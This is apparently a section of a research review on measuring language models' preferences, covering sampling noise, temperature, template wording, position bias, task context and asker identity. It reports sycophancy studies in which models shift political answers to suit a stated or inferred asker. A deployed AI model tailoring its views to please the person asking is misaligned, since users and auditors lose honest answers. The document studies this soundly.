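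### Chance and differences between questions

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates chance from differences between questions in benchmark scores. The method rests on the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance between repeated answers to one question

Wang calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. The same arithmetic works for choices. Suppose a model picks the library over the car park 90% of the time and over the pitch 50% of the time. The library's average share is 70%, so a single answer to one of these two questions, chosen at random, has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each share is 0.2 from the average, so the data variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17.

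In a real study, the estimated shares of variation include chance variation, which Wang subtracts as in analysis of variance. This correction matters most when each question is asked only a few times. In a test with five answers per question, omitting it produced errors of about 70% in the estimated data variance, and adding questions did not reduce them.

Wang applied the method to more than 100,000 pairs of models, comparing the two models in each pair on the same questions. This removes much of the data variance, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Most of the remaining variance usually came from chance differences between repeated answers to the same question. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error due to variation between repeated answers. For two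 training runs of a coding model, the ratio was about one sixth. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore make comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

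All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. The formula and the correction also apply to preference studies, but the proportions may differ. Data variance is a source of error in a benchmark, because another set of questions might have been easier. But in a preference study with a fixed list of options, it is part of what the researcher wants to know, for example that the library does better against the car park than against the pitch.

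### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that sampling a token is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise to a fixed score for each option and taking the highest total. Temperature sets the size of the noise. With two options whose scores differ by d, the probability of choosing the higher one at temperature τ is

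P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

If two options differ by 0.847 in their logits, the model picks the higher one 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 it always picks the higher one, however small the gap, so preferences of 51% and 99% at temperature 1 give the same result.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models rank values, used temperature zero and took stable rankings across identical runs as a sign of genuine propensities. That inference is weak because temperature zero would make even a near-tie look stable. The study's use of five prompt templates is more informative, since a near-tie may flip when the wording changes.

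Lowering the temperature can also make a model look more sensitive to wording. If the library gets 55% under one template and 45% under another, the templates differ by 10 points at temperature 1 and by 100 points at temperature 0. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found this pattern when they gave eight open models a political questionnaire under 300 combinations of language, wording and format. In the four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the variance from random answering but increased the variance between prompts, leaving the total about the same. The shift was much stronger in the Qwen models than in Gemma. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Chance contributed more variance than differences between questions at temperature 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total was similar.

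Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

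The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

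Rounding affects close choices most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. This is because a small change δ in the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at 50% but only 0.01δ at 99%. In a model that reasons first, one changed token can also change the rest of the reasoning.

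So a model close to indifference may give different answers at temperature zero, but their frequencies do not measure its preference because they depend on the server's traffic. If the study runs for weeks, the provider may also replace the model without changing its name, a risk that *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Recording the date of each call and spreading every condition over the whole period make such a change easier to detect.

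### Reading probabilities and counting answers

Reading the model's token probabilities avoids sampling noise and keeps the information that temperature zero discards. It also excludes the effects of the software that picks the tokens. Many services drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which changes how often each answer appears. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, this shifted a median of only about 3.5% of the probability between answers.

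That study also measured the probability that a model would give a valid answer, meaning just a number. This ranged from 0.21 to almost 1 in the conditions kept for the main analysis. Researchers who read probabilities usually rescale those of the permitted answers to add up to 1, which can hide how unlikely the model was to give any of them. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.14 and "B" 0.06, rescaling produces a 70% preference for A, although 80% of its replies would begin with something else. Reporting the permitted answers' total probability before rescaling shows how often this would happen.

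Counting is still necessary for models that reason before answering, and the reasoning can change the result. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen models scored 1.9 points lower on the economic scale and 1.5 points lower on the social scale when they reasoned and wrote an answer before choosing an option than with direct reading. Both scales run from −10 to +10. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

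A model's description of its own distribution is not a substitute for repeated sampling. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination at temperature 1 produced only two different places, while a single request for a full distribution produced 35. The longer list does not show how often the model would choose each place, though it may be a better forecast of where travellers go.

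### The noise floor of a questionnaire

A questionnaire combines many answers into a score, so its scoring rules determine how much random variation in the answers affects that score. Debevc and colleagues worked this out for the questionnaire they used, the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test gives two scores, one from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

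The test's scoring formula is not public, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers to its website and inferred the weights from the scores. Their formula almost perfectly predicted the scores of 50 other sets that were left out of the fitting. In their formula, 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 only the social score, and one neither.

Completely random answers give an average of zero on both scales, but individual runs vary widely. The variance is 3.91 for the economic score and 1.54 for the social score, or standard deviations of 1.98 and 1.24 points. A single score is weak evidence of a model's politics unless it stands out from this noise floor.

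The economic score is noisier because it depends on fewer items. Both scales are 20 points wide, so the 18 economic items have more weight on average than the 43 social items. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points and the social score by 0.47. The variances of independent answers add, and each is proportional to the square of the item's weight. A rough comparison of the variances is therefore 18 × 1.11² = 22.2 for the economic score against 43 × 0.47² = 9.5 for the social score, a ratio of 2.3. The exact weights give a ratio of 2.5.

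About 95% of random runs fall within 3.9 points of zero on the economic scale and within 2.4 on the social scale. A score of −3 from one run is therefore weak evidence of an economic lean but fairly good evidence of a social one. Averaging ten complete runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.63 on the economic scale and 0.39 on the social scale.

A total score near zero can come from either moderate views or random answers, so Debevc and colleagues checked individual items. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored close to the centre, but its most likely answers leaned left on only half of the economic items, which is what random answering would produce. The largest Gemma 3 model's most likely answers leaned left on 71% of them.

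### What more repeats cannot fix

Repeating a prompt averages out only the variation between calls, so choice shares have the same limit as the ratings in the earlier example. Suppose the library's share averages 70% across all suitable templates, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between templates. With one template, the standard error is 11.0 points for 100 repeats and still 10.1 points for 1,000. Using ten templates with 10 repeats each reduces it to 5.5 points with only 100 calls in total. Chawla and colleagues spread their repeats across wordings in this way.

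Extra repeats are worth even less when a model almost always gives the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found this on more than half of the items in an opinion survey. Repeats also cannot make up for testing a single persona. A researcher who uses only the football coach persona will not discover that the model favours the library without it, however many calls they make.

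## How much do wording and answer format matter?

The library example assumed a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between templates. Published results range from almost no effect to a reversed preference, partly because researchers change different things. Some only alter the spacing or add typing errors. Others paraphrase the question, relabel the options, reverse their order, flip a rating scale, or let the model answer in its own words. Researchers intend all of these changes to preserve the question's meaning, but some alter it.

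### When do two templates ask the same question?

By one test, two templates are different questions if a person with settled preferences who understands both could sensibly answer them differently. "Which name do you prefer?" and "Which name do you like better?" are the same question by this test. "Which name would you put first?" is a different question, because someone who prefers Zoe to Adam might still put Adam first in an alphabetical list.

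The last question resembles one in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), for which a language model wrote 50 versions of "Which of these two names do you prefer?", all meant to be equivalent. When asked which it would put first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the name that came first in the alphabet, or the smaller number. These answers were also very consistent. With numbers, only 0.2% contradicted the best-fitting ranking, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" High consistency is therefore not evidence that a template measures preference.

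Some of the other versions are doubtful too. One asks which option has "a greater intrinsic value", and in the ordinary sense 907 has a greater value than 12. This ambiguity may be one reason the choice of template mattered more for numbers than for names.

Researchers can check their judgment that a new template asks the same question by giving it to people as well as models. If people also change their answers, the template may have changed the question. If only models do, the cause is more likely to lie in how models process the prompt. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same text-classification tasks with the same changes to the instructions. Both groups reacted to new sets of answer labels and new label formats, but typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models.

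### A model that always picks the first option

A researcher who counterbalances the order of two options usually reports the average share. This average can hide what the model is doing, as three invented models show.

| Model | Library's share when listed first | When listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
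| Prefers the library, with a strong position bias | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |

The first two models have the same average, although one answers at random and the other follows a fixed rule. The third would pick the library 73% of the time if position had no effect. Its preference adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the library, while the position bias adds 5 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. Counterbalancing stops the bias from favouring either option, but it also moves the measured preference towards 50%.

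A study should therefore report the share for each order. The researcher can then convert both shares to log-odds (6 and −4 for the third model) and average them to recover the preference of 1. This requires precise shares, because with only ten replies per order, the third model would give the same answers as the second about four times in five. Where possible, researchers can get precise shares by reading token probabilities.

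Real models can have this kind of bias. Blumer and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini picked the first option in 51% of name comparisons but only 39% of comparisons between fictional cities. A researcher therefore cannot measure a model's position bias on one set of options and use it to correct results from another.

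### Fifty ways of asking for a preference

Blumer and colleagues used options with no obviously right answer: 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 invented city names. They arranged the items of each kind in a circle at random and paired each item with its two neighbours. Each model saw each pair in both orders under all 50 templates and so made about 20,000 choices for each kind of item. Five models chose between numbers and between names, and four of them also chose between cities.

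All five models preferred larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of comparisons, and names more popular among babies born in 2020, which won 65% to 75%. The preference in the paper's title, for soft, round "bouba" sounds over sharp "kiki" ones, was weaker. Names with more bouba letters won 53% to 62% of comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the five models.

The researchers then calculated a separate win rate for each template. In all 21 distributions they plotted for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the win rates varied more between templates than chance would explain. Their variance components imply that win rates had a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points between templates, depending on the model and the kind of item. In two of the 14 combinations of model and item kind, both involving Gemini 3 Flash, they could not distinguish the variation from chance.

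Templates accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates, and item pairs accounted for 3% to 42%. The remaining 51% to 92% includes both noise and the interaction between templates and pairs, which can't be separated because each template produced only one answer per ordered pair. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 hardly changed the win rates of the three models tested. If near-even choices were common, the lower temperature would probably have changed those rates more, so much of the remainder may be interaction.

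The effect of a template was partly predictable, since one that favoured the first-listed name tended to favour the first-listed city too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, commands such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards" strengthened the bias towards the first option. Questions with a phrase inserted in the middle, such as "in your opinion", pushed some choices towards the second. Templates with words of decision or judgment ("opt for", "endorse") had stronger effects than those about feelings or taste ("affinity", "resonates"), at least on the two measures compared (listing order and alphabetical or numerical order). These patterns are tentative because a language model generated the categories and only three of the 50 templates were commands.

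A few preferences held across almost every template. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities named after places in mythology, the ancient world or the video game *The Sims 4*, and disfavoured those named after medieval trades or chess. Pooling the templates also gave a more coherent ranking of names. When a majority vote across the 50 templates decided each comparison, 7% of the results contradicted the best ranking, compared with 10% to 28% for nearly all of the individual templates.

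### Reversed options and reversed scales

Survey questions usually have more than two possible answers, so researchers can vary more features. In an early study, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and many models favoured the option labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order, the answers became close to uniformly random, regardless of model size.

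Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models of the 2024 generation on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They made ten kinds of change:

- three kinds of typing error
- synonyms for some of the words
- a paraphrase of the whole question
- answer options in reverse order
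- no "don't know" option
- a middle option added or removed
- a plea not to refuse
- a paraphrase combined with reversed options

The study collected 25 replies per version, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models picked the same answer more often when it moved from first place to last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold (in Llama-3.1-8B). Order may not be the only cause, because the answer's number may have changed along with its position. The paper's example keeps the same number on each option, but its description of the method renumbers them.

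Paraphrasing the questions reduced consistency more than substituting synonyms, and reversing the answer options reduced it more than removing "don't know". Eight of the nine models were least consistent when a paraphrase was combined with reversed options. Larger models were more robust. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original answers on more than half of the questions, while the smallest Llama model averaged under 5%.

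However, Rupprecht and colleagues counted a question as fully robust only if the two sets of 25 replies had identical distributions, and chance alone often prevents that. If a model is evenly split between two answers, two batches of 25 replies to the same prompt will match only 11% of the time. Even if it gives one answer 99% of the time, they will match only 64% of the time. The study had no second batch of replies to the original questions, so it couldn't measure how many mismatches were due to chance. Smaller models answered more randomly, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording is probably noise. The shift towards the last option is more convincing because it has a consistent direction.

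Scales create a related problem when a model tends to give high or low numbers whatever the statement. To guard against this, personality questionnaires include statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid crowds". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with about 21,000 people. Scores on opposite statements had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across people, but between 0.61 and 0.81 across models, so models that scored high on one set of statements tended to score high on the opposite set too. Five models gave the same number to every statement.

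Reversing the scores for one kind of statement and then averaging the two kinds cancels this tendency, but it creates the same ambiguity as counterbalancing. A model that answers 4 out of 5 every time scores exactly in the middle. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found similar habits with yes-or-no questions, where some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

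### Do these changes matter compared with real differences of opinion?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether surveys can measure how closely a model's values match those of a culture. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions. They reversed the direction of the answer scale and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of the answer. Answers often shifted by more than 0.114 of the scale's length, which is the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries.

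This comparison makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. A country's average moves little because it combines many people whose differences partly cancel. The models answered at temperature zero, so each answer could only stay the same or change by a whole category. One category is a third of a four-point scale, so an average shift of 0.114 requires about one answer in three to move by one category in the same direction. A shift that large is still far too much for a study that uses a single format to place a model nearer to one country than another.

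A second experiment hid the cultural values in job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which letter they preferred on a four-point scale. Changing the scale to five or six points had small effects, which were statistically significant for five of the six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating produced large shifts on some dimensions, especially long-term versus short-term orientation, and almost none on attitudes to unequal power. Rating the letters separately also gave different results from comparing them.

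### Forced choices and neutral answers

Khan and colleagues also revisited the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country people live in. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it answered "no preference" every time.

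Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely constructed the preferences. Given this result, the ranking shouldn't be described as GPT-4o's view of human worth without mentioning the format. But the forced choices may still be informative, because a model could learn in training to declare all lives equal and still lean towards some countries when it has to choose. The experiment also averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities to different numbers of lives, so it did not recompute the exchange rates. A stronger test would offer GPT-4o a neutral answer when it chooses between ten lives in one country and one in another.

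Models can choose neutral answers for reasons unrelated to indifference. In the World Values Survey experiment, all but the smallest model picked the middle of an 11-point scale more often than any other answer. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that models rarely gave a usable answer without an instruction to choose. An open question avoids both problems, but someone has to interpret the text. The same paper cites earlier work in which models contradicted their multiple-choice answers when they could write freely.

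Researchers can ask each question with and without a neutral option, and report the share of neutral answers next to the forced choices. If a model gives a neutral answer 95% of the time when it can, but favours the library in 80% of forced choices, the forced choices predict its behaviour only when it has to pick a side.

### From one template to a hundred

Benchmark researchers began to treat templates as a sample of the possible wordings and formats in 2023 and 2024. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that led to this change. Sclar and colleagues found that small changes to a template could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and proposed reporting the gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates. Mizrahi and colleagues found that model rankings often changed with the template, and proposed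 summaries such as average performance over many templates.

*The Generation Gap* (2024), a study of values, used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions and averaged the scores. Answers differed between prompts on 56% of the questions. On about a fifth of them, no single answer came up under more than three of the eight prompts.

Testing every question under every template is expensive. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the results from a small fraction of the combinations. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer to question j under template i is

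P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − βj))

where θi measures how much the template helps and βj how hard the question is. If a question has a difficulty of 1, a template with θ = 0.5 gives a 38% chance of a correct answer, and one with θ = −0.5 gives 18%.

With 100 templates and 1,000 questions, there are 100,000 combinations. PromptEval might test 2,000 of them, the same number as running two templates on every question. It spreads the calls evenly, so each template gets 20 questions and each question appears under two templates. A raw score from 20 questions would have a standard error of up to 11 points, and some templates would happen to get easier questions. Fitting all the θs and βs together corrects for this, and the method can also use descriptions of the templates to share information between similar ones. It then predicts the 98,000 missing results and calculates a score for each template.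 The researcher can read the median or the worst 5% from the distribution of these 100 scores. On MMLU, this budget was enough to estimate such figures accurately.

PromptEval does not transfer directly to preferences. A template can raise accuracy across a whole benchmark, but in a choice between two options its main effect applies equally to both options and cancels out. PromptEval could still estimate how templates change the biases that all pairs share, such as a bias toward the first option or the larger number.

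The formula leaves out the interaction between template and option, which the researcher needs to tell whether templates reorder the options. With 50 options and 100 templates, there are 49 × 99 = 4,851 independent interaction terms, too many to estimate separately from 2,000 choices. She can still spread her calls evenly, as PromptEval does, and estimate the variance of the interactions with a mixed-effects model. She would then know how much a typical ranking depends on the template, but not the exact ranking under each one.

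Templates and examples also interact in benchmarks. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that this interaction accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples. This is less of a problem for PromptEval, which averages each template's results over many questions, so many of the interactions cancel. Preference studies compare individual options, so the interactions do not cancel in the same way.

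### Training models to ignore the template

In a master's thesis submitted in July 2026, Sadrieh also tried to reduce the problem through training. A common approach is to train a model on several phrasings of each task. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter, and ordinary training averages the gradients. But for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

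One of the thesis's two methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest parameter changes, finds the majority direction for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. The other, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random and scales up the rest. In tests on four models, the methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples when training updated all of a model's parameters, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance.

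Sadrieh used tasks with known answers and did not test preferences. If a model picks the library under one phrasing and the pitch under another, someone has to decide which answer to train it towards, so the training could create the stable preference that a later study would find. If the phrasings included one with a different meaning, such as "Which would you put first?", the training could also teach the model to ignore real differences in meaning.

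## Do the task and the person asking change the preferences?

In ordinary use, a model seldom answers a bare question about its preferences. It makes choices during a task for a particular person, such as which country to praise in an article for a travel writer. Rewording a question doesn't change the task or the person asking. To test whether these matter, Trhlik and colleagues varied the task, two other researchers varied the stated identity of the person asking, and Anthropic ran similar tests on its Claude models.

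### Five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues placed each question between two lines of text. The line above set the deployment context, for example "You are writing a news article." Other contexts were a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The line below told the model to write the piece and declare which option it preferred. The condition they call neutral had no upper line, and its lower line asked for a written comparison. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its choice. None of the prompts assigned a persona, although the vlog comes close because the model has to write in the presenter's voice.

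The experiments tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the models compared 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South, on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. The second experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of *Utility Engineering*, covering money, human lives, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. The models chose between every pair in both orders, with repeats, making 1.24 million choices in total.

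### What changed with the task

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the country choices in every pair of contexts. Of these 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the two measurable traits.

They also calculated how far the Northern countries ranked above the Southern ones on average, a gap that would be 7.5 positions if every Northern country beat every Southern one. Between contexts, the gap changed by an average of 1.9 positions on matters of taste and 0.4 on the measurable traits. Compared with its own average, every model leaned further towards the South when writing a vlog and further towards the North under the neutral prompt. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, found a consistent preference for the Global North. That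 finding does not extend to language models in general, because Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South on matters of taste.

The rankings of the 50 outcomes were more stable. Their average correlation between contexts was 0.96, although 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The average change was only 2.5 places, too small to lower the correlation much. Outcomes about world events moved least, by 1.4 places, while those about animals and human lives moved about three places.

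Some small shifts reversed comparisons that matter to safety researchers. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates in each of five contexts by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. They report that the largest of the five rates was, at the median, 2.47 times the smallest. For money against human life, the median was 1.89 times.

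These numbers are less reliable than the rankings. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, so ratios become unstable for outcomes near that point. If two outcomes have utilities of 3.0 and 0.3, their ratio is 10. If the smaller utility falls by only 0.2, to 0.1, the ratio rises to 30. Noise alone would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, and the researchers did not measure how much rewording alone would shift the ratios. A ratio of utilities can be read as a number of lives only if the utility of saving lives rises in direct proportion to how many are saved.

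Qwen's median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold when it answered immediately, as the models did in *Utility Engineering*. The exchange rates are clearly fragile, but 2.47 is not a good estimate of how much the task alone changes them.

### How large is the effect of the task?

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 70B with a different wording and at different temperatures, to compare the effect of context with those of wording and chance. Of the comparisons between contexts, 37% were significant (22 of 60), compared with 10% between wordings (3 of 30) and 5% between temperatures (8 of 150). The temperature result is what chance would produce. Chance would also produce three or more significant results in 30 about one time in five, but a separate test on the country ranks detected some effect of wording.

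These percentages do not measure how much of the variation each condition causes, because whether a difference is significant depends on the noise and the number of repeats as well as its size. When Llama 70B had to choose without writing anything first, the number of significant context comparisons rose from 22 to 41, even though the difference in the North–South gap between the neutral prompt and the vlog fell from 2.0 positions to 1.0. The model's choices had become more consistent, which made smaller differences detectable.

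The same problem affects comparisons between models. Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most context-sensitive model and Llama 8B as the least. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude's rank changes were significant, compared with 12% of Llama 8B's, but the average rank change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama 8B. Some of Llama 8B's movement is probably noise, so its true sensitivity may be lower, but the count of significant results exaggerates the difference.

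Correlations give a rough idea of the effect's size. On matters of taste, Llama 70B's country rankings correlated at about 0.92 between contexts and 0.98 between wordings. Rankings of the same 15 countries all have the same variance, so the correlation between two rankings estimates the share of variance they have in common. Changing the task therefore affected about 8% of the variance and changing the wording about 2%, with noise included in both figures. By this measure, the task mattered about four times as much as the wording, and both mattered far less than which countries were being compared.

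Most of the movement in Llama 70B's North–South gap came from the vlog.

| Context | Gap, original wording | Gap, alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Without the vlog, the contexts differ by about 0.5 positions, not much more than the 0.33 by which rewording moved the vlog result. The rewording was also light, replacing "writing" with words such as "producing" or "composing", and "declare" with "state". The 50 templates that Blumer and colleagues used varied much more. The evidence supports only the claim that the task mattered more than light rephrasing when one model compared countries.

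### The neutral prompt is also a context

Every model leaned further North in the neutral condition than it did on average, and in the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit post differed more from the other contexts than the neutral condition did. The neutral answers were therefore not near the middle of the results, which is a reason not to treat them as the model's real preferences and the other answers as distortions.

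The models' writing suggests a reason. Under the neutral prompt they wrote formal prose with a vocabulary close to that of their news articles, and they hedged with words like "perhaps" and "seems" more often than in any other context. Asking for a written comparison invites a particular kind of text, just as asking for a vlog does. A prompt with no writing task is also a context, because a bare question with two lettered options looks like a survey.

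The study therefore has no condition that shows what the model prefers apart from any context. An average over the five contexts depends on their weights, as in the library example. Equal weights would give vlogs a fifth of the total, which is probably far more than their share of real use.

### A changed preference or a guess about the author?

The contexts may amount to different questions under the test applied earlier to templates. A person who would rather live in Switzerland could still write a vlog script in praise of Brazil because it makes a livelier video. A model might likewise choose the country that a typical vlogger would choose. The Reddit condition was also the only one with an instruction to argue for the model's position. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, context pairs that included Reddit produced 39% larger rank shifts than the other pairs, and some of this difference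 may come from that instruction.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. In a follow-up study, researchers could let the model finish the script and then ask which country it prefers. In a separate conversation, they could ask it which country a typical vlogger would pick. If only its prediction about the vlogger changed with the task, the model would probably be writing in character. If its own answer also changed, the case for a real shift would be stronger, though the finished script might still influence that answer.

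The distinction matters less to someone who uses the model to write articles, because readers see the choice that ends up in the text, whatever produced it.

### When the asker states a political identity

A model's guess about what the user expects can also affect its answers to plain questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. The researchers collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test, to a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and to questions from Pew's opinion surveys of Americans. They kept the questions the same and changed only the sentence before them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

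For each survey question, they calculated whether each model's answer was closer to the distribution of answers from real Democrats or from real Republicans. The table shows the range across models for the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

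The conservative sentence reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points. It also moved five of the six models from left to right of the midpoint on the Political Compass Test. The shift was far larger than the variation between repeats and also appeared at temperature zero.

A model could take the phrase "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore tried a less direct version, in which the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This version does not read as an instruction to play a role, but it still moved the answers to the right, though by less. At least part of the effect seems to be the model adjusting its answers to suit the person asking, which is called accommodation.

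The models' left lean disappeared when the asker claimed to be a conservative, but it changed little when the asker didn't mention politics. In a smaller test on 30 questions, the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework, or a retiree filling in a survey. Average shifts ranged from 0.008 to the left to 0.035 to the right, compared with a shift of 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

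### Accommodation or a ceiling?

Across the 500 questions, the average shift to the right was eight times the average shift to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models already answer as if the asker leans left when the prompt doesn't say who is asking, so telling them the asker is a progressive changes little. If so, the left lean that many audits have found is partly accommodation to a presumed left-leaning asker.

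A ceiling effect would produce the same asymmetry. Models that already answer like Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions have less room to move left than right. The progressive sentence moved them left by 10 to 17 of the 23 to 30 points available, or roughly half. The conservative sentence moved them right by roughly 40% to 80% of the points available in that direction. The two shifts are much closer in size as shares of the available room than in raw points.

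The distance measure also limits how close a model can get to a group's answers. Suppose a question has three ordered answers, and 60% of Democrats choose the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model gives a single answer. If it picks the first, it is on average half a step from the Democrats, or 0.25 of the scale. If it picks the second, it is 0.35 away, and the third is further still. A model that already picks the first answer therefore cannot move closer to the Democrats, whoever is asking.

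This also makes the eightfold ratio unreliable. The leftward shift in the main experiment was only 0.010, compared with 0.081 to the right. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four sets of answers, the leftward shift was zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The large shift to the right remained.

Törnberg and Schimmel also report that models with a stronger left lean moved further right when a conservative asked. The correlation was 0.80, which they interpret as evidence of accommodation rather than a fixed ideology. But models that start further left have more room to move right. The shift is also measured from the initial lean, so an error in measuring the lean affects the shift too. With only six models, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

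Asking models what the asker wants to hear gives more direct evidence. On the 30 most partisan questions, with no identity stated, models named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When the researchers asked models who was likely to be posing the questions, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

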